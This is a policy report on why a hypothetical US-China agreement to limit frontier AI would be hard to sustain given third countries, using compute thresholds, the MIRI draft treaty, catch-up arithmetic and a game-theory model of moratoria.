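# Why a permanent US-China agreement to limit frontier AI is hard to keep: the role of third countries

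## What a two-country agreement on frontier AI would be, and who stands outside it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese organisations build most of them, so proposals to limit the most advanced systems usually begin with an agreement between the United States and China. Analysts sometimes compare such an agreement to a cartel, in which the leading suppliers of a product agree to restrict it, though neither government uses the word. As of late November 2026 the two countries had agreed no limit on frontier AI, so this report is about how long a hypothetical agreement could last.

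A cartel is vulnerable to suppliers that never joined, which economists call the competitive fringe. When the members cut output, these suppliers can expand and take their customers, as oil producers outside OPEC have done. Under a US-China agreement to limit frontier AI, the fringe would be third countries, meaning every state other than the United States and China. Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states are all building AI capacity, and their governments increasingly treat it as a supply they must secure, like energy. Many of them are middle powers, meaning states with real economic or technical weight in AI but no developer at the frontier.

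### A cap on capability and a restriction on access

The word "cartel" can cover two different arrangements. One is a capability cap, an agreed limit on how advanced new AI systems may become. Nobody can measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet, so drafters usually write the cap as a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers already use compute thresholds for milder purposes. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 classes a general-purpose model as a frontier model above 10^26 operations and places safety duties on its developer, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

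Under a cap, the United States and China would both stop at an agreed limit on AI capability. Supporters of a cap usually fear that a developer could lose control of a more advanced system, or that somebody would misuse it. On that view, even one system past the limit is too dangerous, so a single outsider that builds one defeats the cap, however few customers it has.

Under an access restriction, the leaders may keep building frontier models but decide together who else may use them. Their motive might be to keep hacking tools away from criminals, or to hold on to a commercial or military lead. An outsider can undermine the restriction without reaching the frontier, by supplying a substitute that is good enough for the excluded customers. A bank that wants a model to sort its correspondence needs a far less capable one than an army that wants to find flaws in an enemy's software. The restriction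 could therefore fail for ordinary commercial uses and still hold for the few uses that require the best model.

Suppose the leaders are at 100 on some scale of capability and the best outsider is at 80. If the leaders stop at 100, the outsider has 20 points to cover and can take as long as it likes. The compute it needs to reach 100 also falls each year through algorithmic progress. If the leaders keep building and only withhold access, they may be at 130 by the time the outsider reaches 100. The outsider is then 30 points behind instead of 20, but its customers have everything the leaders could have sold them on the day the restriction started.

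A cap would probably need an access restriction to protect it, because the two governments would want to keep other countries from reaching the level at which they had stopped. The most convenient way to do that would be to withhold advanced chips, as Washington already does on its own. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* adds that the same rule brought closer scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. Any government that is refused chips has a reason to build sovereign AI, meaning capacity that it can run and control without another government's permission. Measures to defend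 a cap could therefore increase the number of outside countries that threaten it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks took shape during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. He and Donald Trump established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both points. The official Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), reports both but uses only the term "artificial intelligence".

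According to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the dialogue falls under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade talks, lead it. They held a first session during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September and promised another before the end of November. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. It was also unclear what notice each side would give the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

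Placing the AI talks under trade exposes them to the two countries' tariff dispute. The truce in that dispute dates from October 2025 and, after a two-month extension, expires in January. Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) relays reports that Washington is preparing new tariffs on China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. If the truce lapsed, the same two officials would have to handle both the dispute and the AI talks. The new tariffs would also fall on some of the third countries whose cooperation a lasting limit would need.

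Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in prepared remarks in New York. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He did not promise to slow development, and he expected competition to continue. Shared testing methods could one day help enforce a cap, since two governments cannot enforce a limit on capability if they measure it differently. Each government can also use these methods to release its own models with more confidence and without delay.

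Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI systems make. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Xinhua wording in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is looser. In it, Xi speaks of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Even in Bessent's version, the understanding would limit only how armies use AI, so a state could comply fully while training a model of any size and selling it to anyone.

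Trump went a little further. He told reporters that he and Xi would implement "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if rules would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). He did not say what the guardrails were. The two leaders are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in the United States.

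### Why neither government will slow down

The American refusal is explicit. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). After Shenzhen, Bessent repeated that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead.

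The evidence about Beijing is less direct. Trump said that leaving AI alone "is China's position also". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports this claim alongside Xi's more measured call to keep AI under human control. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post, discussed at length by the Center for American Progress, that observers widely took as Beijing's terms. The post called for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition, and for proof that any American rules would bind American companies as firmly as Chinese ones. Those are conditions for talking about rules on dangerous capabilities, not about a general slowdown, which on the record so far Beijing has not offered and Washington has not requested.

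The think tank had wanted an "AI red phone", an agreed definition of the threats that would justify slowing down, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI systems, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The incident channel is roughly the red phone, but the talks produced no published definition of a threat and no announced working group on pacing. The report also inferred from Bessent's remark that Chinese cooperation might change his mind, if he ruled out a pause only because China would refuse.

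Bessent's argument against a pause could also be made about a country other than China. If Beijing did pause, an American or Chinese official could say that a pause was impossible because some third country with a capable laboratory would not join, and this argument would grow stronger the longer the pause lasted. Two-country proposals look sufficient in 2026 because China is the only country about which an American official can make this argument with much force.

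Washington and Beijing also disagree about which countries should take part in governing AI. Asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be an adequate framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, with talks with Washington alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The United States will talk to China but rejects any global authority. Both are also courting third countries, China through the World AI Cooperation Organization it launched and the United States through Pax Silica, its international initiative on AI supply chains. A pact that limited frontier AI and divided it between the two would work against both efforts.

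An access restriction is closer to what is on the agenda than a cap. The Center for American Progress reports that in late August Bessent previewed talks on guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By then the administration had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for some weeks. The United States did this alone, and it affected many countries. In the cartel comparison, it corresponds to one supplier cutting off customers while its rivals keep selling.

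### The gap between the two leaders and everyone else

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of concentration along the AI supply chain, uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI to count 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68, and the rest of the world 17, or about a tenth. With 164 models in one year, the count uses "frontier" more loosely than "the most capable in existence", so the 17 are better evidence that third countries can build competent models than that any of them matches the leaders.

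Akimitsu also measures concentration by nationality, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index that competition authorities use. The index takes each participant's share of the total, squares it, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the concentration index, a single supplier scores 10,000 and two equal suppliers score 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same score. Measured by the developer's country, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 (3.4 equal countries) to about 5,539 in 2026 (1.8 countries). American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Measured by firm, the same models had an index of around 490 in 2025. Many companies are therefore competing, but almost entirely within two jurisdictions.

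The last point in that series covers 23 models released through July, and Akimitsu marks it as provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives 5,539, and moving one model from the largest group to the smallest would lower the index to about 5,009. The index can pass 5,000 only if one country has released more than half the models, so the rise above that level reflects an imbalance between the leaders and is weak evidence about outsiders. The full-year 2025 count is a better guide to outsiders, and its shares put the index between 4,040 and 4,150.

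Schwab and colleagues use a stricter standard. They study twenty "AI middle-power" jurisdictions, including the European Union, chosen because no developer headquartered there had trained a model with 10^26 or more operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. The sample therefore excludes any country with a frontier developer and is not a census of third countries. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below that threshold. As of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered in the twenty jurisdictions would have breached a cap of 10^26 operations, but some might have breached a lower one.

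Use of models is more lopsided still. On OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 and American developers about 33 percent, according to Akimitsu, leaving roughly 1 percent for everyone else. These figures cover one platform on one date and exclude large companies that buy directly from a developer, so they cannot represent worldwide use. They do suggest that the main substitute for American models today comes from China, the other prospective member of the cartel. If only Washington restricted access, customers could turn to Chinese models. If Beijing joined, customers would lose their largest alternative, and third-country developers, who have few customers now, would have an opening.

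Akimitsu uses cloud computing revenue to estimate who owns computing capacity, which counts of models do not show. The three largest providers, all American, hold 63 percent of the market. Revenue does not show where a company's data centres are, and many American ones are abroad, where the host government controls the land, power and permits. Further up the supply chain, the United States and China depend on others. Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and two South Korean firms and one American firm share the market for high-bandwidth memory. Each of these is a chokepoint, a stage of production controlled by so few firms or states that they can stop the rest. China also controls one, producing about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium.

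### Open-weight models as a starting point

Outsiders can start from open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. A company in Jakarta or Warsaw can download one, train it further on local data and sell the result, skipping the most expensive step, the original training run. The company still needs chips to serve its customers, and many more to train its own successor to the model.

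Most open-weight models come from China, as a result of Chinese policy. Openness was the main theme of Xi's speech launching the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Center for American Progress describes free, downloadable models as a centrepiece of China's global AI strategy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and White House officials accused Chinese laboratories of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger rival). The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, met resistance from American technology companies, and exempted the models from its unpublished framework for frontier releases. American developers' models therefore face more restrictions in the United States than the Chinese models they compete with.

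Distillation also complicates access restrictions, because anyone allowed to query a frontier model can collect its answers and train another model on them. Every customer the leaders approve is therefore a possible source of a substitute. Stricter approval prevents this, but it also increases the number of excluded customers who want a substitute.

If the two governments wanted to cut off the supply of models to those outside the agreement, the obvious measure would be a ban on new open-weight releases. Such a ban is plausible. The Center for American Progress notes that some experts heard in the second theme of Xi's speech, on keeping AI secure and controllable, a hint that Beijing might restrict open models if they caused security problems. But companies, universities and individuals in many countries already hold copies of open models, and they would keep any released before the ban took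 effect.

How much capability outsiders would keep depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its arrival in a model anyone can download. If the lag is L months, outsiders would keep roughly what the frontier offered L months before the ban. Under a cap set at today's frontier, they would have only L months of the leaders' past progress to make up, with no deadline. Under an access restriction, their models would be L plus twelve months behind the frontier after a year, less whatever progress the outsiders had made themselves. A short lag would therefore weaken both arrangements at the start, and it would continue to weaken a cap.

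The ban would also apply only within the two countries. A French or Canadian developer could keep publishing models unless its own government forbade it, and those models would face far less competition than they do now.

### The case for ignoring third countries

Many people in Washington would say that the countries outside an agreement matter little, because none of them can catch up. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that the United States was first and China second, and suggested that no other country was close. The argument is roughly that a frontier laboratory needs talent, energy and capital, all in quantity and at the same time, and that every third country lacks at least one of them. Some have money and power stations but few experienced researchers. Others have researchers whose best prospects lie in California, or expensive electricity, or investors who will not put tens of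 billions into one company. On this view, the United States and China can settle the matter between themselves.

Schwab and colleagues describe a similar conclusion from Anton Leicht, a critic of current thinking on middle powers. He argues that these states, lacking a frontier developer, absorb AI's disruptive effects but capture few of the gains, and that their reflex towards sovereignty leaves them on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they would do better to govern how people deploy AI models. His argument is about influence over American and Chinese developers. Even if he is right, a cap might not hold, because a state with no influence over OpenAI might still train a model that breaks the limit ten years later.

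The figures support the sceptics in the near term. Third countries account for 17 of 164 models and perhaps a hundredth of the traffic on OpenRouter, so a short pause between the two leaders would probably hold without them. A permanent agreement would be harder to sustain. The claim that each country lacks an ingredient applies to countries on their own, but most of the ingredients can be traded or moved. Capital crosses borders, researchers emigrate, and a state with spare electricity can host machines that a richer one pays for. Energy may even be a disadvantage for the leader. In the United States a typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, by Akimitsu's account, and some 2,600 gigawatts of projects are in the queue. A country that can connect a data centre faster has something to offer, though it would still need the chips.

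Current domestic law in most of the middle powers would not stop a developer from exceeding a US-China cap either. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas of AI governance they examined, but only 22 percent of the provisions are legally binding. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample requires model developers even to submit to evaluation, which is a far lighter demand than a ceiling on training.

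One measure of how far the sceptics are right is the delay between the leaders' first training run at a given scale and the first by a third-country developer. If the delay shrinks from one threshold to the next, the sceptics' view is failing, and if it grows, the two governments have time. Models built from scratch are better evidence than adaptations of Chinese ones, because only an original training run proves that a country has the people to do it. A joint frontier-scale run using one member's money, another's electricity and a third's engineers would directly counter the argument that each third country lacks some necessary ingredient. Customers' responses when a leader withdraws its models are also evidence, since they may wait for the models to come back, switch to a Chinese substitute or pay for something of their own. The June 2026 cut-off was a brief first test of this.

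## A draft treaty led by the United States and China, and how long its limit could hold

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to cap AI capabilities, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to hold back artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They accept that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today and offer it as a goal to work towards. The draft would put the United States and China jointly in charge, and it sets out how other countries would be treated.

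### What members would give up

The draft treaty would bar member states from letting anyone train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations above which Californian law treats a model as frontier. It is also below the compute used to train near-frontier models of 2025 such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model each year. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Many of them have open weights, which nobody can recall, so the draft allows these models to stay in use but limits further training of them to 10^23 operations.

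Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. The developer would submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 operations.

So that these limits could be enforced, members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors can enter. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 training operations, and the other figures in this table are calculated by multiplying from that one.

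| Size of training run | Rule for member states | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Permission needed above this | 7.3 days | 1 or 2 |
| 10^23 | Ban above this on further training of older models | 73 days | 13 |
| 10^24 | Ban above this on new models | 2 years | 128 |
| 10^26 | None (California's frontier threshold, for comparison) | 200 years | 12,800 |

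A low cap leaves a wide margin for surprises, but many more outsiders could exceed it. At 2025 prices, the 128 chips needed for a training run of 10^24 operations would cost about $4 million. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find a data centre of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A small company in a non-member state could therefore exceed the cap without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues would not expect the resulting model to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, but the margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

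The limit on further training of older models looks even weaker. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could lawfully keep out of inspectors' sight, would reach 10^23 operations in about ten weeks. Outsiders would probably start with an existing open-weight model, so they would reach this limit first.

Members would also have to stop some research, because a ceiling on compute doesn't stop algorithms from improving. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on spreading a training run over many small sites and on designing more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

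An Executive Council would oversee the treaty, with the United States and China as its first two members. It would make decisions and amend the treaty by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Other member states could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. The Council could add members, and might admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI development.

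### What would happen to states that stayed out

Scher and colleagues begin with inducements to join. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Each purchase of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent, because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Non-members would face a presumption of denial for both AI chips and the machines that make them. A further clause would stop members from selling non-members any other chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process without special authorisation. That covers the processors in phones and ordinary computers, so a state that refused to sign could lose much more than its AI industry. It could still rent AI chips in member states, under monitoring, but the coalition could withdraw that access too.

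If these controls failed, members could turn to economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft also allows Protective Actions as a last resort, or sooner in an emergency. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could act alone, against a member or a non-member, on credible evidence that the target was working towards ASI. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had gone and not annex territory. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

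A non-member would have made no such promise and could respond to a strike as it would to any other. The Council would review each action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. A state could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it pursued ASI.

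### The source of "a couple of years"

Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A US-China agreement without global enforcement, they write, would "fall to the next closest actor, likely in a couple of years".

The estimate comes without a calculation. Its source is *AI Trends: Countries*, a web page from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, consulted on 10 October 2025. Data on countries' current models can show how far the third-placed country trails the leaders. Using that lag as a forecast assumes that the third country would keep its present pace after the leaders stopped, but much of its progress may depend on American chips, Chinese open-weight models and research from both countries. The first half of the estimate has held up well enough, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke,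 2026) uses an American lead over China of about seven months.

The estimate also covers only the time an outsider would need to reach the level at which the two powers had stopped. According to the paper, nobody knows how far that level is from superintelligence. The agreement could fail well before anything dangerous existed if Washington or Beijing saw a third country catching up and decided to resume development.

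### The arithmetic of catching up

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls every year, and this algorithmic progress works in the outsider's favour. Scher and colleagues use a rate of three, meaning that a given level needs a third of the compute a year later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates that range from three to sixty. The outsider's own compute may grow as well. If a dangerous capability needs R times the compute that an outsider has, and if algorithmic progress cuts the requirement by a factor a each year while the outsider's compute grows by a factor c, the time to reach it is

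T = ln R ÷ ln (a × c)

Suppose the outsider has 1/100 of the compute it needs, and its compute does not grow. If the shortfall shrinks by a factor of three each year, it is 33 after one year, 11 after two, 3.7 after three and 1.2 after four, and it closes after about 4.2 years. The next table gives the time for other rates, including six, a middle value for illustration, and 1.5, a guess at what a research ban might achieve.

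| Yearly algorithmic progress | Outsider's compute stays flat | Compute doubles yearly | Compute quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 3x | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 6x | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |

Scher and colleagues cite an Epoch AI study that found the compute behind frontier models growing four to five times a year, so quadrupling roughly matches the leaders' own pace. An outsider under export controls would probably be slower, at least at first. Doubling each year seems a reasonable guess for a rich state that still has suppliers. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, that gives 2.6 years, close to the "couple of years" in the draft.

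If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the outsider's compute stays flat, increasing the leaders' head start from 100-fold to 1,000-fold adds only 2.1 years before the outsider catches up. The leaders could not extend their head start under a cap, because they would have stopped at the limit.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which a steady yearly rate doesn't capture. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An equally large advance the day after signing would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4.

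Algorithmic progress would also make inspection harder. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run at the 10^24 ceiling would after 4.2 years produce a model as capable as a run of 10^26 operations does today. To give the same protection, the limit of sixteen unmonitored chips would have to fall to one after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

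### Why slowing research would buy more time

A cap that also slowed research would lower a, the factor by which algorithms improve each year. If a ban cut a from 3 to 1.5, an outsider with flat compute would need 11.4 years instead of 4.2. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and outsiders learn from them through published papers, open-weight models and staff who change jobs. If those developers stopped improving their methods, outsiders would have to do more of the work alone. The ban on better chip design would also slightly slow the growth of the outsider's compute.

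The gain depends on slowing research and holding down the outsider's compute at the same time. If research slows to 1.5 but the outsider's compute doubles every year, the time falls back to 4.2 years, the same as under a cap with no research ban when the outsider's compute stays fixed. The two governments would therefore have to keep chips from outsiders for as long as they suppressed research at home.

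Treaty members would also have to keep researchers from moving to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them may be critical. Numbers that small make monitoring practical, and the draft provides for interviews, checks on where people work and auditors inside high-risk organisations. But the ban would also put sought-after engineers out of work, and third countries short of experienced researchers could hire them. Barnett warns that researchers who moved to uncooperative states would undermine the restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite a programme that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work after the Cold War, which suggests that the cheapest remedy would be to keep paying the AI researchers.

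### How governments could lose the option

Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so his paper on how such a regime could become impossible is not independent evidence that the regime would work. He lists fifteen pathways to failure and rates each by how hard it would be to reverse. Some involve hardware that governments can no longer trace, and others involve cheaper or more dispersed training that makes a compute threshold useless. A third group begins when somebody trains a dangerous model, and the last group is political.

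The geographic spread of AI development falls in the political group, and Barnett rates it difficult to reverse. He reasons that the United States and China are now both the main AI developers and the dominant powers, so each could bring its allies into an agreement. If more countries develop advanced AI, an agreement has to satisfy more governments. If more countries also stop aligning with either power, neither power can bring them in. In his table of how the pathways interact, such geopolitical changes make chips harder to track, weaken deterrence and make states more likely to refuse inspection. They can also lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model.

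Hardware in uncooperative states is another way the limit could fail. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could manage a small number of such states, but that tracking would become infeasible if they held enough untraced chips. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but he notes that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. For a cap, that number matters more than their share of the total, because a country with one percent of the world's chips may have enough for one large training run.

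The prospect of a cap could increase those numbers, since Barnett expects some governments to stockpile chips if they see a prohibition coming. Scher and colleagues outline six stages for reaching their treaty, with binding limits starting only in the third. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 corresponds to a measure in the second stage. A government that took this plan seriously would have several years to buy chips.

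Barnett recommends that governments trace existing chips, sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and offer those buyers remote access through large cloud companies instead. He would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later. These steps make sense for a government that wants to keep the option of a cap, but third countries would see them as a way to keep other countries dependent, because a country that rents its computing from an American company has no sovereign AI. The policy could therefore reduce the supply of chips while giving third countries more reason to hide them.

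Barnett considers five of the pathways almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued algorithmic progress and new approaches that get more capability out of less training compute, and the other three begin with a dangerous model. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and no known method proves that somebody has deleted every copy. If a state outside the treaty trained and released a dangerous model, stopping further training would no longer contain the danger, and the two powers would have to police the use of AI everywhere. Barnett wants governments to act early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it.

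### How an agreement would end

Finke makes less optimistic assumptions. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed a compute cap, some states with a modest capacity for frontier AI have not, and the signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres. A great power's main reason to comply would then be to avoid damaging its reputation.

His recommended treaty would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. Five years is already long compared with the catch-up times. If progress is threefold a year, an outsider that began 100 times short of the dangerous level would reach it before the first term ended.

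Finke's treaty would also let a signatory withdraw on four months' notice, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft. He bases the figure on a scenario in which a non-signatory that was well behind has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to train again by the time the outsider was ready. Finke includes the clause largely because he assumes that such a non-signatory exists, and says he would otherwise leave it out. Under his design, a single outsider's purchase of chips could therefore be enough to end the cap.

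Finke also considers a treaty with no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. He thinks one likely example would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. A lawyer could object that this change was foreseen, since people have discussed the possibility for years.

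The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a close parallel to a US-China cap on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed, with no end date, to limit their defences against each other's missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, and George W. Bush said publicly that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Outsiders were only partly the cause, since the Soviet Union had also collapsed. But an American or Chinese president could also justify leaving an AI cap by saying the country needed to be free to deal with third parties.

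### A game between a frontrunner and a laggard

Whether a state would want to stay in a moratorium depends on what it hopes to win and what it fears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models this as a game between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses to race towards ASI or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. C is on the same scale as the payoff for winning, so C = 2 means that losing control of ASI is as bad as two safe victories are good.

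The frontrunner's lead, Δ, and the uncertainty about how to build ASI, σ, determine its chance of winning if both states make the same choice:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing while the other pauses improves a state's odds by a factor of e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Comparing the payoffs gives the lowest cost of catastrophe at which each state prefers to pause, provided that the other is pausing too:

Frontrunner: C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

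Laggard: C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

The two formulas differ in one term, each state's own chance of losing. The more likely a state is to lose a safe contest, the more it must fear catastrophe before it will accept one. So the laggard must fear catastrophe more than the leader does, and the difference grows as the gap between them widens.

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize (W = 1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1) and neither state is ahead. Each state then pauses if the harm from a catastrophe, C, is at least about 1.6. If one state has a lead of Δ = 0.2, it has an 88 percent chance of winning. This frontrunner prefers to pause even if a catastrophe would do no harm, because it expects to win anyway, but the laggard pauses only if C reaches about 3.6. When C is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner would pause even while the laggard raced, which is called Subversion.

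The laggard's threshold falls to about 1.6 if uncertainty doubles, and to about 2.2 if the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve both states' interests if they fear loss of control enough. They point to signs that this fear is growing, but add that most states do not yet seem to fear it enough.

The model has only two players. The paper says that more states might build significant capacity in future and, based on earlier work, predicts that additional players would leave less room for a moratorium, but it does not model this. Any conclusions about third countries must therefore be inferred from the two-player game. One way to do this is to treat the United States and China as a single frontrunner that has paused, and a third country as the laggard.

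On the same assumptions, with a large lead of Δ = 0.5, racing raises the third country's chance of winning from 0.7 to 2.9 percent. Even a government with no fear of catastrophe would gain only about 2 percent of the value of a safe victory, which modest sanctions or rewards could outweigh. But under a cap the gap would tend to close, and once it had, the same government would gain nearly 20 percent by racing. Keeping it in the agreement would then take sanctions or rewards about ten times as large, so inducements that were generous in the first year might not be enough in the fifth.

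The real temptation to keep going could be stronger than in this model, where a state that pauses remains in the contest and may still win. Under the MIRI draft, the two powers would stop for decades, and an outsider that kept going would have no rival. But a middle power has long lived with other countries' technological lead and may care less about coming first, which would lower W and make a pause easier to accept.

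The fear of catastrophe also concerns third countries more directly than the rest of the superpowers' rivalry does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China could let one side's rival overtake it, trigger a war, or end with humanity losing control of AI. The two powers could reduce the first two dangers by bargaining. But loss of control could begin in any country able to build ASI, so a government that feared it would have a reason to join the treaty, and the two powers would have a reason to stop any government that did not join from building it.

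### Whether nearly every state would join

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states through the two countries' influence, their lead in AI, the benefits of membership and, where necessary, sanctions. They think a coalition worried enough about artificial superintelligence could absorb the remaining developers or suppress their work.

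The limit could plausibly hold in the short run. If both powers refused to sell chips and models to a country, it would have very few other suppliers. Most states do not aim to build frontier AI and would lose little by signing. The chokepoints in the chip supply chain are also in a handful of countries, most of them closely aligned with the United States.

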